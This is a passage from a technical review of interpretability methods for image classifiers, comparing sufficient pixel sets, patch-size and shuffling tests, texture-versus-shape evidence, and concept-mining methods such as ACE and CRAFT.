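Kelly and colleagues compared the most accurate network of each family. Average overlap ranged from 0.14 between EVA Giant and Inception V4 to 0.30 between ConvNeXt and ViT Large. The value for EVA and Inception is low partly because their pixel sets differ in size. If one set covers 5.2% of the picture and the other 22.4%, the coefficient can't exceed 0.38 even when the smaller set lies inside the larger, and random sets of these sizes would score about 0.08. The comparison also used only the top-ranked set for each network, so two sets with little overlap might still each be sufficient for both networks.

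### The dispute over grids

An earlier comparison of network families, *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022), used squares on a fixed grid. It used a search method from Shitole and colleagues, who had found that searching over single pixels took too much computation. Their method selects the most relevant squares from a heat map, then combines them step by step, keeping only a limited number of combinations each time.

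Jiang and colleagues asked whether a network is compositional, combining evidence from several parts, or disjunctive, needing only one of several alternatives. They found that distillation, in which a transformer learns to imitate a convolutional network, made transformers less compositional and more disjunctive, like convolutional networks. The size of the receptive field had a smaller effect.

Kelly and colleagues object that these sets are minimal only in squares, not in pixels. On a grid of 49 squares, each square covers 2% of the picture, so the search can't find anything smaller, and an average ConvNeXt set would be only two or three squares. They also object to the grid search's stopping rule, which accepts a region if its probability reaches a chosen fraction of the whole picture's probability. If that fraction is low enough, any region passes, even one the network labels differently.

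The severity of the second problem depends on the required fraction and the picture. Under Shitole and colleagues' 90% rule, if the whole picture gives the class a probability of 0.8, a region must reach 0.72, so no other class can score higher. If the whole picture gives only 0.3, a region passes with 0.27, even though another class might score 0.4. The problem therefore matters mainly for pictures that the network classifies with low confidence.

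ReX has the opposite weakness, the lack of a minimum confidence mentioned earlier. Kelly and colleagues leave open whether there should be one.

Even without these objections, the small ReX sets of EVA Giant wouldn't contradict what Jiang and colleagues found about transformers, because the size of a sufficient set doesn't show whether a network is compositional or disjunctive. A compositional network that combines four tiny details needs less area than a disjunctive one that accepts any large piece of the object.

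### Optimizing a soft mask

SEAMS, a method that Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) present in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, avoids choosing pixels one by one. It gives every pixel a visibility between 0 and 1 and adjusts all of them together by gradient descent. For each pixel it learns a positive number $u$, from which it computes the mask:

$$M = \text{clip}\left(\alpha\,\frac{u}{\text{mean}(u)},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

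The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. The method also learns the budget $\alpha$, which controls how much of the picture stays visible. Because the pixels share this budget, raising one pixel's visibility lowers that of others, and most values end up close to 0 or 1.

SEAMS fills the hidden areas with a mixture of two altered copies of the same picture, one heavily blurred and one strongly distorted. It then minimizes

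$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x})) - g(x) \rVert^2\right] + 2\alpha$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $\tilde{x}$ the partly hidden one, and $\mathcal{A}$ a random change such as a rotation or a crop. The function $g$ is the output that the mask should preserve, for example the probability of one class. The term $2\alpha$ penalizes large masks. The method has no threshold, so it can accept a small loss in the preserved output for a smaller mask.

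In one picture of an ice-cream sundae, a small vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. SEAMS kept part of the white scoop to preserve the "ice cream" class and the brown drizzle to preserve "chocolate sauce". Each mask was limited to about 1.5% of the picture.

To compare architectures, Trędowicz and colleagues computed masks for this transformer, ViT-S/16, and for a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. They measured the overlap between two masks as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. When they repeated the optimization for the same network with different random seeds, the overlap averaged 0.62 for the transformer and 0.60 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Between the two networks, it was only 0.13. They conclude that different architectures often rely on different evidence.

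The low overlap between the networks is clearly not noise from the optimization, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The seeds changed only the search for a mask, so each high overlap figure is for masks from the same trained network. In Carter and colleagues' experiment, pixel subsets found for one ResNet18 failed on another of the same design. Two separately trained copies of ViT-S/16 might likewise produce different masks, but testing this would require running SEAMS on both.

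Trędowicz and colleagues also tested each network on the other's masks, keeping the top 10% of pixels and interpolating between them to fill in the rest.

| Source of the 10% | Probability of the right class, ViT-S/16 | Probability of the right class, ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Mask for ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Mask for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |

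The transformer did about as well with the masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny as with its own. The ConvNeXt-Tiny masks also beat random pixels by about 9 points, a demanding comparison because interpolating between evenly spread pixels restores much of the picture. Many pictures probably contain more evidence than either network needs, and each optimization selects one part of it. A difference between two masks therefore doesn't show that the networks use different evidence when given the whole picture.

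### Do errors come from smaller or larger sets?

Carter and colleagues found that the sufficient subsets of misclassified pictures were smaller than those of correctly classified ones, and concluded that wrong answers often rely on sparse patterns without much meaning. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite in all 15 of their networks, which needed more of the picture, on average, when they were wrong. After allowing for differences between networks, the increase was 2.6 percentage points of the picture's area. They call this effect small and its practical importance uncertain.

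The two studies replaced hidden pixels in almost the same way, with zeros after the usual normalization, so the baseline value is an unlikely cause. The studies differ in most other respects.

| | Carter and colleagues | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | Predicted class reaches a fixed probability | Predicted class is on top, at any probability |
| Pictures included | Only those whose whole-picture probability reaches the threshold | No minimum probability |
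| Dataset | CIFAR-10, ten classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Networks | Three small convolutional networks | 15 larger networks, six of them transformers |
| Search | Backward selection | ReX |

The stopping rule alone could reverse the result. Suppose we add groups of pixels to an empty picture in a fixed order, and the network has two classes. In a correctly labelled picture, the predicted class leads the other by 0.5 logits after one group and gains another 0.5 with each further group. In a wrongly labelled picture, it trails by 1 after one group and by 0.5 after two, then leads by 3 when the third group adds a misleading detail. If the predicted class only has to lead, the correctly labelled picture needs one group and the wrongly labelled one needs three. If it has to reach a probability of 0.9, which requires a lead of 2.2 logits, the correctly labelled picture needs five groups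 and the wrongly labelled one still needs three.

The choice of pictures may have the same effect. With a threshold of 0.99, Carter and colleagues' analysis includes only high-confidence errors, which a small misleading pattern could plausibly cause. Kelly and colleagues also included low-confidence errors. When two classes are nearly tied, a network may need most of the relevant pixels to rank its final prediction first.

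Carter and colleagues ruled out confidence as the reason misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets. Among the images they included, the networks were less confident about the misclassified ones, which should have made those subsets larger. This comparison doesn't show whether leaving out errors below the confidence threshold affected the result. However, they found smaller subsets for errors at every threshold they tried, so leaving out those errors is probably not the whole cause.

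Some ImageNet pictures have more than one reasonable label. In Kelly and colleagues' study, two ConvNeXt networks called a picture labeled "home theater" a "television", which counts as an error. Such pictures may need larger sufficient pixel sets because they contain several objects that could each fit a different label. Kelly and colleagues say that the effect of faulty labels on their comparison still needs study.

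The stopping rule seems the most likely main cause, but neither study varied it while keeping everything else the same. An experimenter could run each search twice on the same network and pictures, stopping once at a fixed probability and once when the predicted class ranks first. Comparing correct and wrong answers with similar whole-picture confidence would show how much of the difference comes from the errors themselves.

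## Patch size and feature complexity

Feature complexity is the amount of computation a network needs to extract a feature from the image, which is different from how much of the image the feature covers. A network that can label an image from a small patch is therefore not necessarily using a simple feature. Judging complexity by the patch size at which a network's score rises relies on the common assumption that small patches isolate colours, edges and textures, larger ones add parts such as eyes and wheels, and the largest add the arrangement of those parts.

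### Why size seems to track complexity

The design of convolutional networks gives the assumption some support, because both the receptive field and the number of computing steps grow from layer to layer. A unit in the first layer may respond to a region only 3 pixels wide and can do little more than compare neighbouring colours. A unit many layers later responds to much of the image and can combine parts that earlier layers detected.

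Wider receptive fields also make networks more accurate. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* compares five networks whose last convolutional layers have receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels. The researchers trained them on ImageNet, on 37,322 animal photographs in 50 classes, and on 75,471 hand-drawn sketches in 125 classes. Widening the receptive field helped most with the sketches, which have no colour or surface texture, and least with the animals.

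The networks with wider fields also had more adjustable weights. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers enlarged the 11-pixel network until it had as many weights as the 227-pixel one. Its accuracy rose only slightly, and it still classified sketches less accurately than a normal-sized network with a 15-pixel field.

These results show that seeing more of the image helps, but they do not show that features that span a larger area are more complex. Depth and receptive field grow together in ordinary convolutional networks because of their design, but BagNets are deep and have a small receptive field, and the first layer of a vision transformer can already span the whole image.

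### Fragments that carry the most class information

A second argument for the assumption comes from before deep learning. Ullman, Vidal-Naquet and Sali (2002), in *Visual features of intermediate complexity and their use in classification*, asked which pieces of a picture reveal most about whether it shows a face or a car. They scored each piece, or fragment, by its mutual information with the class:

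$$I(C, F) = H(C) - H(C \mid F), \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the picture belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is 1 if a detector finds the fragment in the picture and 0 otherwise. The entropy $H(C)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the class is before the search for the fragment. $H(C \mid F)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, so the difference is how much information the fragment provides about the class.

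Suppose half the pictures in a collection show faces, so $H(C)$ is 1 bit. A detector finds a certain eye fragment in 80% of the faces and 10% of the other pictures, which is 45% of all pictures. Faces make up 89% of the pictures with the fragment, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.50 bits, and 18% of those without it, which leaves 0.68 bits. The average is 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.68 = 0.60 bits, so the fragment contributes 0.40 bits. The table compares it with two other invented fragments.

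| Fragment | Found in faces | Found in other pictures | Likelihood ratio | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark spot | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.09 bits |
| Eye region | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.40 bits |
| Whole face | 10% | 0% | unlimited | 0.05 bits |

The dark spot appears in nearly every face but also in most other pictures. The whole face is conclusive evidence when it matches, but a stored picture of one person's face matches few other people. The likelihood ratio is the share of faces that contain a fragment divided by the share of other pictures that contain it, and it measures how strong the evidence is when the fragment is present. The whole face has the highest ratio, although it gives the least information overall. A search for the highest-scoring patches of a class has the same weakness, because it can find patterns that are strong evidence for the class but rarely appear in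 it.

Ullman and colleagues took more than 10,000 candidate fragments from 138 faces and 40 cars. They assumed that 5% of pictures belong to the class, which gives an initial uncertainty of 0.29 bits. The best face fragment removed 0.20 bits of that uncertainty. Fragments were typically most informative when they covered 11% of the object's area, or about a third of its width, but the best size had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

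They then compared face detectors built from fragments of different sizes. Fragments of the best sizes detected 95.6% of faces with no false alarms. Fragments a third of that area detected 97% but raised false alarms on 30.4% of the pictures without faces. Fragments three times the area raised no false alarms but detected only 39% of faces.

Even these results are about detail more than area. Large fragments could also be highly informative if their resolution was reduced. All the selected car fragments came from pictures of only 20 × 40 pixels. A large blurred fragment and a smaller sharp one can contain a similar amount of detail, and Ullman and colleagues count both as features of intermediate complexity.

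The decline at large sizes also depends on the detector. Enlarging a region can't remove information about the class, because the larger region still contains the smaller one. The measured information fell because the detector required a close match to one stored image fragment, and large fragments rarely match. A trained network can accept many variants of the same large structure. Ullman and Epshtein's *Visual Classification by a Hierarchy of Extended Fragments* reports that fragments built up from smaller parts were significantly more informative than similar fragments not built this way. The 2002 result is therefore good evidence about rigid templates for faces and cars, but much weaker evidence about the best feature size for a neural network.

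### Four combinations of size and complexity

A feature can need a small or a large area, and it can need little or much computation. All four combinations are possible.

| Feature | Area needed | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| The yellow of a petal | Small | Little |
| The word on a small sign | Small | Much |
| A sky that fades from dark blue to pale at the horizon | Large | Little |
| Two wheels joined by a bicycle frame | Large | Much |

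A network can detect yellow from a few pixels by adding up their red, green and blue values with suitable weights. A word on a sign may also fit into a patch 40 pixels wide, but reading it requires finding the strokes, joining them into letters and keeping the letters in order. Detecting that lettering is present is much easier, and may be all BagNet-33 needed to do when it counted lettering as evidence for "book jacket".

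A network can detect the fading sky by subtracting the average brightness of the upper half of the picture from that of the lower half. This is a single weighted sum, as simple as the one for yellow, but it covers the whole picture. A small crop of the same sky hardly shows the change in brightness. The bicycle also needs a large area, but the network must detect the wheels and the frame and then check how they fit together.

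A curve of score against crop size can't distinguish these cases. Yellow and the word would both raise the score at small sizes, while the sky and the bicycle would both need large crops. Finding out how complex a feature is requires measuring the computation directly.

### Measuring complexity by decoding

The mutual information between a picture and its class does not depend on how hard that information is to extract. Encrypting the picture leaves the mutual information unchanged, although the picture becomes nearly useless to anyone without the key. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a measure that counts only the information a limited decoder can recover.

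They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and extracted 10,000 recurring patterns, ten per class, from the last layer before the class scores. Each pattern is a feature, and its value $z$ states how strongly the pattern occurs in a given picture. They then tried to compute that value from each earlier stage of the network with a linear formula, which can only multiply the stage's outputs by fixed weights and add them up. If $R_l^2$ is the share of the feature's variation that the formula recovers from stage $l$, and the feature is scaled to a variance of 1, its complexity over $n$ stages is

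$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} R_l^2$$

If linear formulas recover 80%, 90%, 90%, 100% and 100% of a colour feature's variation at the five stages of a network, the average is 92% and the feature's complexity is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. If they recover 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of another feature's variation, the average is 36% and the complexity is 0.64. Both features can be fully recovered at the last stage, but the network needs more stages to produce the second.

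The measure assumes that every stage presents information in the form best suited to a linear formula. A stage might instead hold all the information needed for a feature in a form that a linear formula can't use until a later stage transforms it, and the score would then overstate how much computation the feature needs. The score also describes how this particular network computes the feature, and another network might do it in fewer steps.

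Fel and colleagues sorted the 10,000 features into 150 groups and examined 30 of them. The simple groups included sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features for trademarks and parts of people were of medium complexity. Ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers were among the most complex. The low complexity of watermarks is consistent with the distinction between noticing lettering and reading it.

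The study did not measure how much of the image each feature covers. One of its analyses distinguishes "local" from "distributed" features, but these terms describe whether one unit of the network or many carry a feature, and the distinction showed no clear relation to complexity. The layer that supplied the features doesn't show how large they are either, because its theoretical receptive field is larger than the image. A patch of sky is often broad and a whisker is thin, which suggests that complexity and size don't always go together in practice, though these are only examples from a selection of groups.

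An experimenter could test the relation by combining the two methods. They would find the smallest crop that keeps, say, 90% of each feature's value in the whole picture, then measure how strongly crop size correlates with complexity across all 10,000 features. The strength of that correlation would show whether the common assumption holds for that network.

### When networks learn simple and complex features

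Fel and colleagues also checked how early in the 90 passes of training a linear formula could recover each final feature. Complex features tended to appear later. The correlation between complexity and time of appearance was nearly 0.5, so complexity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in timing, and some complex features must have appeared early and some simple ones late.

Simple and complex features also pass through the trained network differently. ResNet-50 has shortcut connections that copy the output of one block to the next without computation. From the third block on, these shortcuts carried almost all the information for the 100 simplest features. The 100 most complex features built up gradually, with contributions from both the shortcuts and the computing layers.

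Fel and colleagues measured each feature's importance by averaging the size of its contribution to the class logit. After the first pass through the training data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, simpler features were generally more important. The most important 1% of features became simpler during training, while the average complexity of all features rose and then levelled off.

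Their measure of importance partly reflects how often a feature appears. A feature that adds 1 to the logit in every picture averages 1, while a feature that adds 10 in one picture out of a hundred averages 0.1, even if it decides that picture's label. When the researchers removed the most complex features step by step, the network's performance declined noticeably, although few of those features mattered much individually. A size curve averaged over many pictures has the same bias towards common features and can hide rare ones that decide particular pictures.

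Complex features also changed more when the researchers added random noise to the pictures. If enlarging a crop or surrounding it with grey disturbs complex features similarly, patch probes will miss them more often than simple ones, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Shuffling the pieces of a picture

Patch shuffling cuts a picture into a grid of squares and puts them back in random order. Unlike a test that shows only a smaller part of the picture, it keeps the colours and the contents of every square but destroys their arrangement. A network that uses only local evidence should therefore lose less accuracy than one that relies on where the parts are.

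Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, compared people and 12 networks on 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories. They divided the pictures into a 3 × 3 grid (squares about 75 pixels wide) and a 6 × 6 grid (about 37 pixels wide). In separate tests they removed the colour or smoothed away fine texture with a filter that preserves strong edges. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose a category by name. The table shows what share of their accuracy on unaltered pictures people and six of the networks retained.

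| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
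| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Every network in the table kept more than 80% of its accuracy with squares 75 pixels wide, so these networks seldom needed the overall outline to sort the pictures into 16 categories. But the photographs were easy, because the researchers had mostly chosen those that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence.

The much larger losses with 37-pixel squares are harder to interpret. Burgert and colleagues say the finer grid destroys "local shape", but it also cuts through the parts themselves. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches doesn't use the arrangement of those patches. About 43% of its possible patch positions fall entirely within one square on the 3 × 3 grid, but only about 2% do on the 6 × 6 grid. All its other patches would contain pieces from different places in the original picture. A network that doesn't use arrangement could therefore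 fail badly on the finer grid, so ResNet-50's fall to 27.6% doesn't show that it uses relations between parts.

The fragment detector of 2002 had no explicit record of how its fragments were arranged. Its response to faces still fell as Ullman and colleagues cut the face images into 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 pieces and shuffled the pieces, because the finer grids cut through more of the fragments it detected.

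The scoring rule affects the comparison between people and networks. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, whereas people picked one of the 16 names or marked the picture as unclear. When the researchers accepted the network's highest-scoring category instead, ConvNeXtV2's accuracy on the finer grid rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, close to the human 76.3%. The basic ResNet-50 reached only 36.1% under the same rule.

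Another approach avoids visible cuts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of generated pictures that contain the same pieces, arranged to show a different object in each. A pair counts as correct only if the network labels both pictures correctly, which happens by chance less than 2% of the time. A model that only collects evidence from the separate pieces would give both pictures the same label, so it could never get a pair right.

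A high score shows that a network uses more than the pieces alone. The study's claim that success requires the global arrangement of the parts is slightly too strong. A patch that straddles the border between two pieces has different content in each picture, so a network could use these patches without combining distant parts. Networks with high scores also did well on other tests that depend on shape, including tests with noisy pictures.

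### Scrambling features inside the network

Cutting up a picture damages its parts as well as their arrangement, so *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* scrambles the network's internal features instead. A base network with a small receptive field turns the picture into a grid of feature lists, one for each position. A follow-up network, which can combine information from the whole grid, then learns to classify from these lists. Moving the lists to other positions between the two networks changes their arrangement but leaves every local feature intact.

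In the ordinary order, when the base network had a small receptive field, the follow-up network raised accuracy a great deal for sketches but relatively little for ImageNet and the animal photographs. The extra layers alone could not explain the gains, because a follow-up network that processed each position separately helped only slightly.

The researchers also trained follow-up networks on features rearranged in one fixed order. This reduced the gain on sketches and eliminated it on the two photographic datasets. A fixed rearrangement destroys no information, since anyone who knows the order can undo it. But the small windows of a convolutional layer then cover features from unrelated places, which makes the arrangement much harder to use. The result shows that these networks benefit when related features are next to each other.

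In another test, the researchers trained the follow-up network on features in their normal places and scrambled them after training. Accuracy fell sharply for sketches and only a little for animals, with ImageNet in between. Some of the loss could have occurred because the network had never received scrambled features. As a check, the researchers swapped features only between neighbouring positions. This did much less harm, so the large-scale arrangement probably mattered, although a milder disturbance would do less harm in any case.

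Averages over ImageNet hide large differences between classes. For each class, the researchers divided the score after scrambling by the score before it. The score penalizes both missed pictures and false alarms. With an 11-pixel base network, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 on ImageNet and from 0.61 to 0.96 on the animal photographs. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebra lost little, while water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among the classes that lost most.

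Burgert and colleagues found a similar pattern by shuffling the pictures themselves. Corn, spider's web, zebra and stone wall were unusually resistant to the 6 × 6 shuffle. Zebra appears in both lists despite the different methods, which is good evidence that networks can recognize zebras largely from local stripes. A single curve of accuracy against patch size for all of ImageNet would mix such classes with others that require much larger patches.

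### When a wider view needs a smaller crop

In the feature-scrambling study, the researchers also searched for each network's own MIRCs, the smallest crops that it still recognizes. At each step, they cut four corner crops, each 75% as wide and high as the previous crop, and enlarged them to 224 pixels.

Networks with larger receptive fields had smaller MIRCs. The 227-pixel network could label a zebra from a small crop of its face or stripes, while the 11-pixel network needed a larger piece, especially in sketches. The researchers explain that a wide receptive field allows more specific features, so one well-recognized part is enough, whereas a network limited to simpler features needs more of them, from a larger area. Smaller sufficient crops therefore go with more complex features here, contrary to the common assumption.

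Follow-up networks that received features in their normal places reduced the difference between the base networks, but those trained on scrambled features did not. This supports the researchers' explanation, since only the networks with normally placed features could easily build larger features from small ones.

Enlargement may account for some of the difference. After five cuts a crop is 53 pixels wide, and the program magnifies it about four times. A unit with an 11-pixel receptive field then covers less than 3 pixels of the original picture, so details that fit inside the field before enlargement no longer do. The 227-pixel network still covers the whole crop. Also testing each crop at its original scale would show how much of the effect remains without enlargement.

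The smallest MIRCs can also be misleading. Many animal photographs still had a correctly labelled crop at the tenth level, where crops are only about 13 pixels wide. The researchers attribute this to classes that the networks tend to predict when they can't identify a picture. A tiny crop from such a class may contain no evidence for it.

### Texture or local shape?

The assumption that small patches correspond to texture comes largely from a 2019 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used an algorithm to give the shape of one object the texture of another, then asked people and networks what each picture showed. People mostly answered according to shape, while convolutional networks mostly answered according to texture.

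Burgert and colleagues object that these pictures did not isolate texture. The algorithm also transferred colours and pieces of contour, so a picture of a boat with the "texture" of a chair contained recognizable bits of chair. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. A conflict between two cues also shows which one determines a network's answer, but not how much accuracy the network would lose if either were removed.

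Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time. The basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture and 72% when they applied the 6 × 6 shuffle. In a separate test on all of ImageNet, the shuffle reduced accuracy more than the smoothing did for 88% of classes. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

The two treatments differed in strength, however. By the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Even if a network depends on both cues equally, removing half of one will often do less damage than removing four-fifths of the other. The measures also show the shuffled pictures keeping 100% of their original texture, but they can't go above that value, so they don't capture the extra edges that the cuts create. Burgert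 and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them and may add artefacts such as visible blocks.

The evidence against a fixed bias in convolutional networks is stronger. The same ResNet-50 design kept 27.6% of its accuracy on the finer grid after basic training and 61.8% after modern training. Modern training may include altered images that resemble shuffled ones, which would make part of this gain specific to the test. Networks trained on aerial photographs also depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

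The dispute is partly about terminology. Researchers count a 30-pixel piece of contour as part of the "texture" when an algorithm copies it onto another object, but as "local shape" when shuffling destroys it. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* avoids this problem by classifying features only as local or global, and gives a dog's nose as an example of a local shape. The evidence is more consistent about local versus global features than about texture versus shape. The older convolutional networks could do a great deal with local detail, including local shapes, so success on a small patch doesn't show that a network uses texture.

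### A test for relational features

A relational feature depends on how parts are arranged, such as a bicycle frame joining two wheels. A large patch can score high even if the model doesn't use such a feature, because the patch may contain a single decisive detail or many weak ones that add up. Comparing the patch with its pieces can rule out both explanations.

Let $d(x)$ be the logit of the class in question minus the logit of one chosen rival. Let $L$ be the large patch, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ its smaller sub-patches, and $\bar{d}_{\text{shuffled}}$ the average of $d$ over many random rearrangements of the pieces of $L$. The gain from arrangement is

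$$G = d(L) - \max\left(\max_i d(s_i),\ \bar{d}_{\text{shuffled}}\right)$$

The patch is evidence for a relational feature only if $G$ is clearly above zero. Three hypothetical networks, all equally confident about a patch showing a whole bicycle, show why both comparisons are necessary.

| What the network needs | Whole patch | Best sub-patch | Shuffled pieces | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wheel | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
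| As many bicycle parts as possible | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Two wheels joined by a frame | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without the shuffled pieces for comparison, the network that adds up parts would seem to use their arrangement, because the whole patch scores 2 higher than every sub-patch. BagNets add up parts by design.

The sub-patches should cover several sizes and positions. The experimenter has to present them in the same way as the large patch, since enlarging only the small ones would change the scale of their details. Choosing the best of many sub-patches gives them an advantage through luck, which makes the test stricter, but the large patch must not get the same advantage. If the experimenter picked the large patch for its high score, the comparison should use its average score over slightly shifted versions.

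Shuffling pieces of an image can destroy parts as well as their arrangement, for example when a cut runs through a wheel. Where possible, the cuts should run between parts. The experimenter can also control for the cuts by covering them with thin grey strips and comparing the shuffled image with an unshuffled one that has the same strips. Repeating the test with larger and smaller pieces shows at what scale the arrangement begins to matter.

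A positive gain doesn't prove that the feature is complex. The fading sky would also produce one, because no small piece shows the change in brightness and shuffling destroys it. Testing the network on a heavily blurred copy of the large patch can separate the two cases. If the score stays the same, the broad layout of light and colour is enough for the network. If the score falls, the network needs finer detail as well as the arrangement, as it would to recognize the bicycle.

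## Finding and naming the patches typical of a class

A patch's score describes only one place in one picture. So to describe what a network has learned about a class, researchers collect patches from many pictures, group similar ones, rank the groups by how strongly and how exclusively they support the class, and name each group, for example "police logo". Lists of the highest-scoring patches, like those Brendel and Bethge made with BagNets, show the strongest evidence for a class but not how often such patches occur.

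### Frequent is not the same as class-specific

Suppose a detector finds a certain pattern in $n_c$ pictures of class $c$ and in $n_o$ other pictures. A simple measure of the pattern's selectivity is the share of these pictures that belong to the class:

$$s = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_o}$$

In a hypothetical collection of 100 pictures of police vans and 900 of other street scenes, asphalt appears in 95 of the van pictures and 450 of the others, so its selectivity is 95/545, or 17%. A police logo appears in 60 van pictures and 5 others, so its selectivity is 92%. A pattern unrelated to police vans would score 10%, since vans make up a tenth of the collection. Asphalt is more common than the logo in van pictures, but it isn't specific to them, because its score is not far above chance.

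A pattern's selectivity depends on the other pictures. If they were 900 animal photographs, 30 of which showed asphalt, the selectivity of asphalt would rise to 76% even if the van pictures stayed the same. The formula describes only the collection, so finding out whether a network uses a pattern takes a separate test.

### From patch mining to neural networks

Researchers began searching for frequent and distinctive patches before neural networks became the standard classifiers. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches*, Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012) took patches from unlabelled pictures, from 80 × 80 pixels up to the whole picture. When they grouped the patches by a simple description of their edges, many groups contained patches that did not look alike.

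They improved the groups in rounds. For each group, they trained a detector to distinguish its members from patches of random internet photographs. They then ran the detector on the half of the collection they hadn't used for training, and its five strongest detections became the new group. The two halves swapped roles after each round because a detector can memorize its training examples, in which case the group never improves. The groups usually settled after four or five rounds.

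Singh and colleagues ranked the final groups by the strength of their detections and by a version of the selectivity formula that compared the whole collection, rather than a single class, with the random photographs. Highly ranked groups included horses' legs, whole plates and the corners of trains. They excluded patches without edges, such as clear sky, at the start, so they couldn't have found that a plain colour was typical of something.

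This kind of mining shows what is typical of the photographs in a class. In *BubbLeNet*, Matzen and Snavely (2015) instead used a convolutional network to choose the patches. They gave it "bubble images", which show one soft-edged spot of a picture and are blank elsewhere, and moved the spot to where the network was most confident of the right class. Networks trained only on ordinary pictures did no better than guessing on bubble images, much like the networks that Ouarti and Carmona later tested with patches on a black background. Further training on a mixture of ordinary and bubble images fixed this, but the patches then reflect what the retrained network has learned, not the original one.

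### ACE and its segments at three scales

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE, a method for describing a trained network without changing it. They applied it to Inception-V3, using 50 training pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes. ACE divides each picture into segments, or connected areas of similar colour. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments. In a picture 299 pixels square, the average segments have the areas of squares 77, 42 and 33 pixels wide, respectively.

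Ghorbani and colleagues chose three scales to capture objects, parts and textures. But even at the coarsest scale, the average segment covers only 7% of the picture, so it will often contain just part of an object.

ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey and records its activations, the numbers that a late layer computes. It sorts the segments of a class into 25 groups with similar activations, keeps the 40 most typical segments of each group and drops groups that come from only one or a few pictures. Two car windows, one twice as large as the other, landed in the same group, as expected after enlargement. But ocean segments formed three groups, for wavy, calm and shiny water.

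ACE measures importance with a score called TCAV. The program moves the activations of each class picture slightly towards those of a group's segments, and TCAV is the share of pictures whose class score rises. A group that raises the class score a little in every picture gets the maximum of 1, while a group that raises it a lot in half of them gets only 0.5.

The results show that frequency and importance need separate measurements. Asphalt appears in almost every police van picture but was unimportant to the network, whereas the "Police" lettering and the tyres were important. For basketball, the most important group of patches showed players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training pictures of basketball and found a jersey in 48. Asphalt and jerseys both appear in nearly all pictures of their class, so frequency alone would not have shown that only the jerseys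 were important to the network.

Ghorbani and colleagues also placed segments from the four most important groups at random on a blank picture. The network labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 classes, including zebra, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Guessing would give 0.1%. The segments are therefore often enough for the network to recognize the class, even without their usual arrangement. The collages that it mislabelled may have lacked evidence from that arrangement or from patterns outside the top four groups.

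### CRAFT and overlapping concepts

ACE assigns each segment to a single group, even if the segment shows both a saw blade and a tree trunk, and the grey filling may affect the activations. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems. It enlarges random crops instead of segments, since training commonly includes crops. It takes them from every picture that the network assigned to the class, rightly or wrongly, because the aim is to describe the network rather than the human labels.

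Let each row of a table $A$ hold the activations for one crop. CRAFT approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

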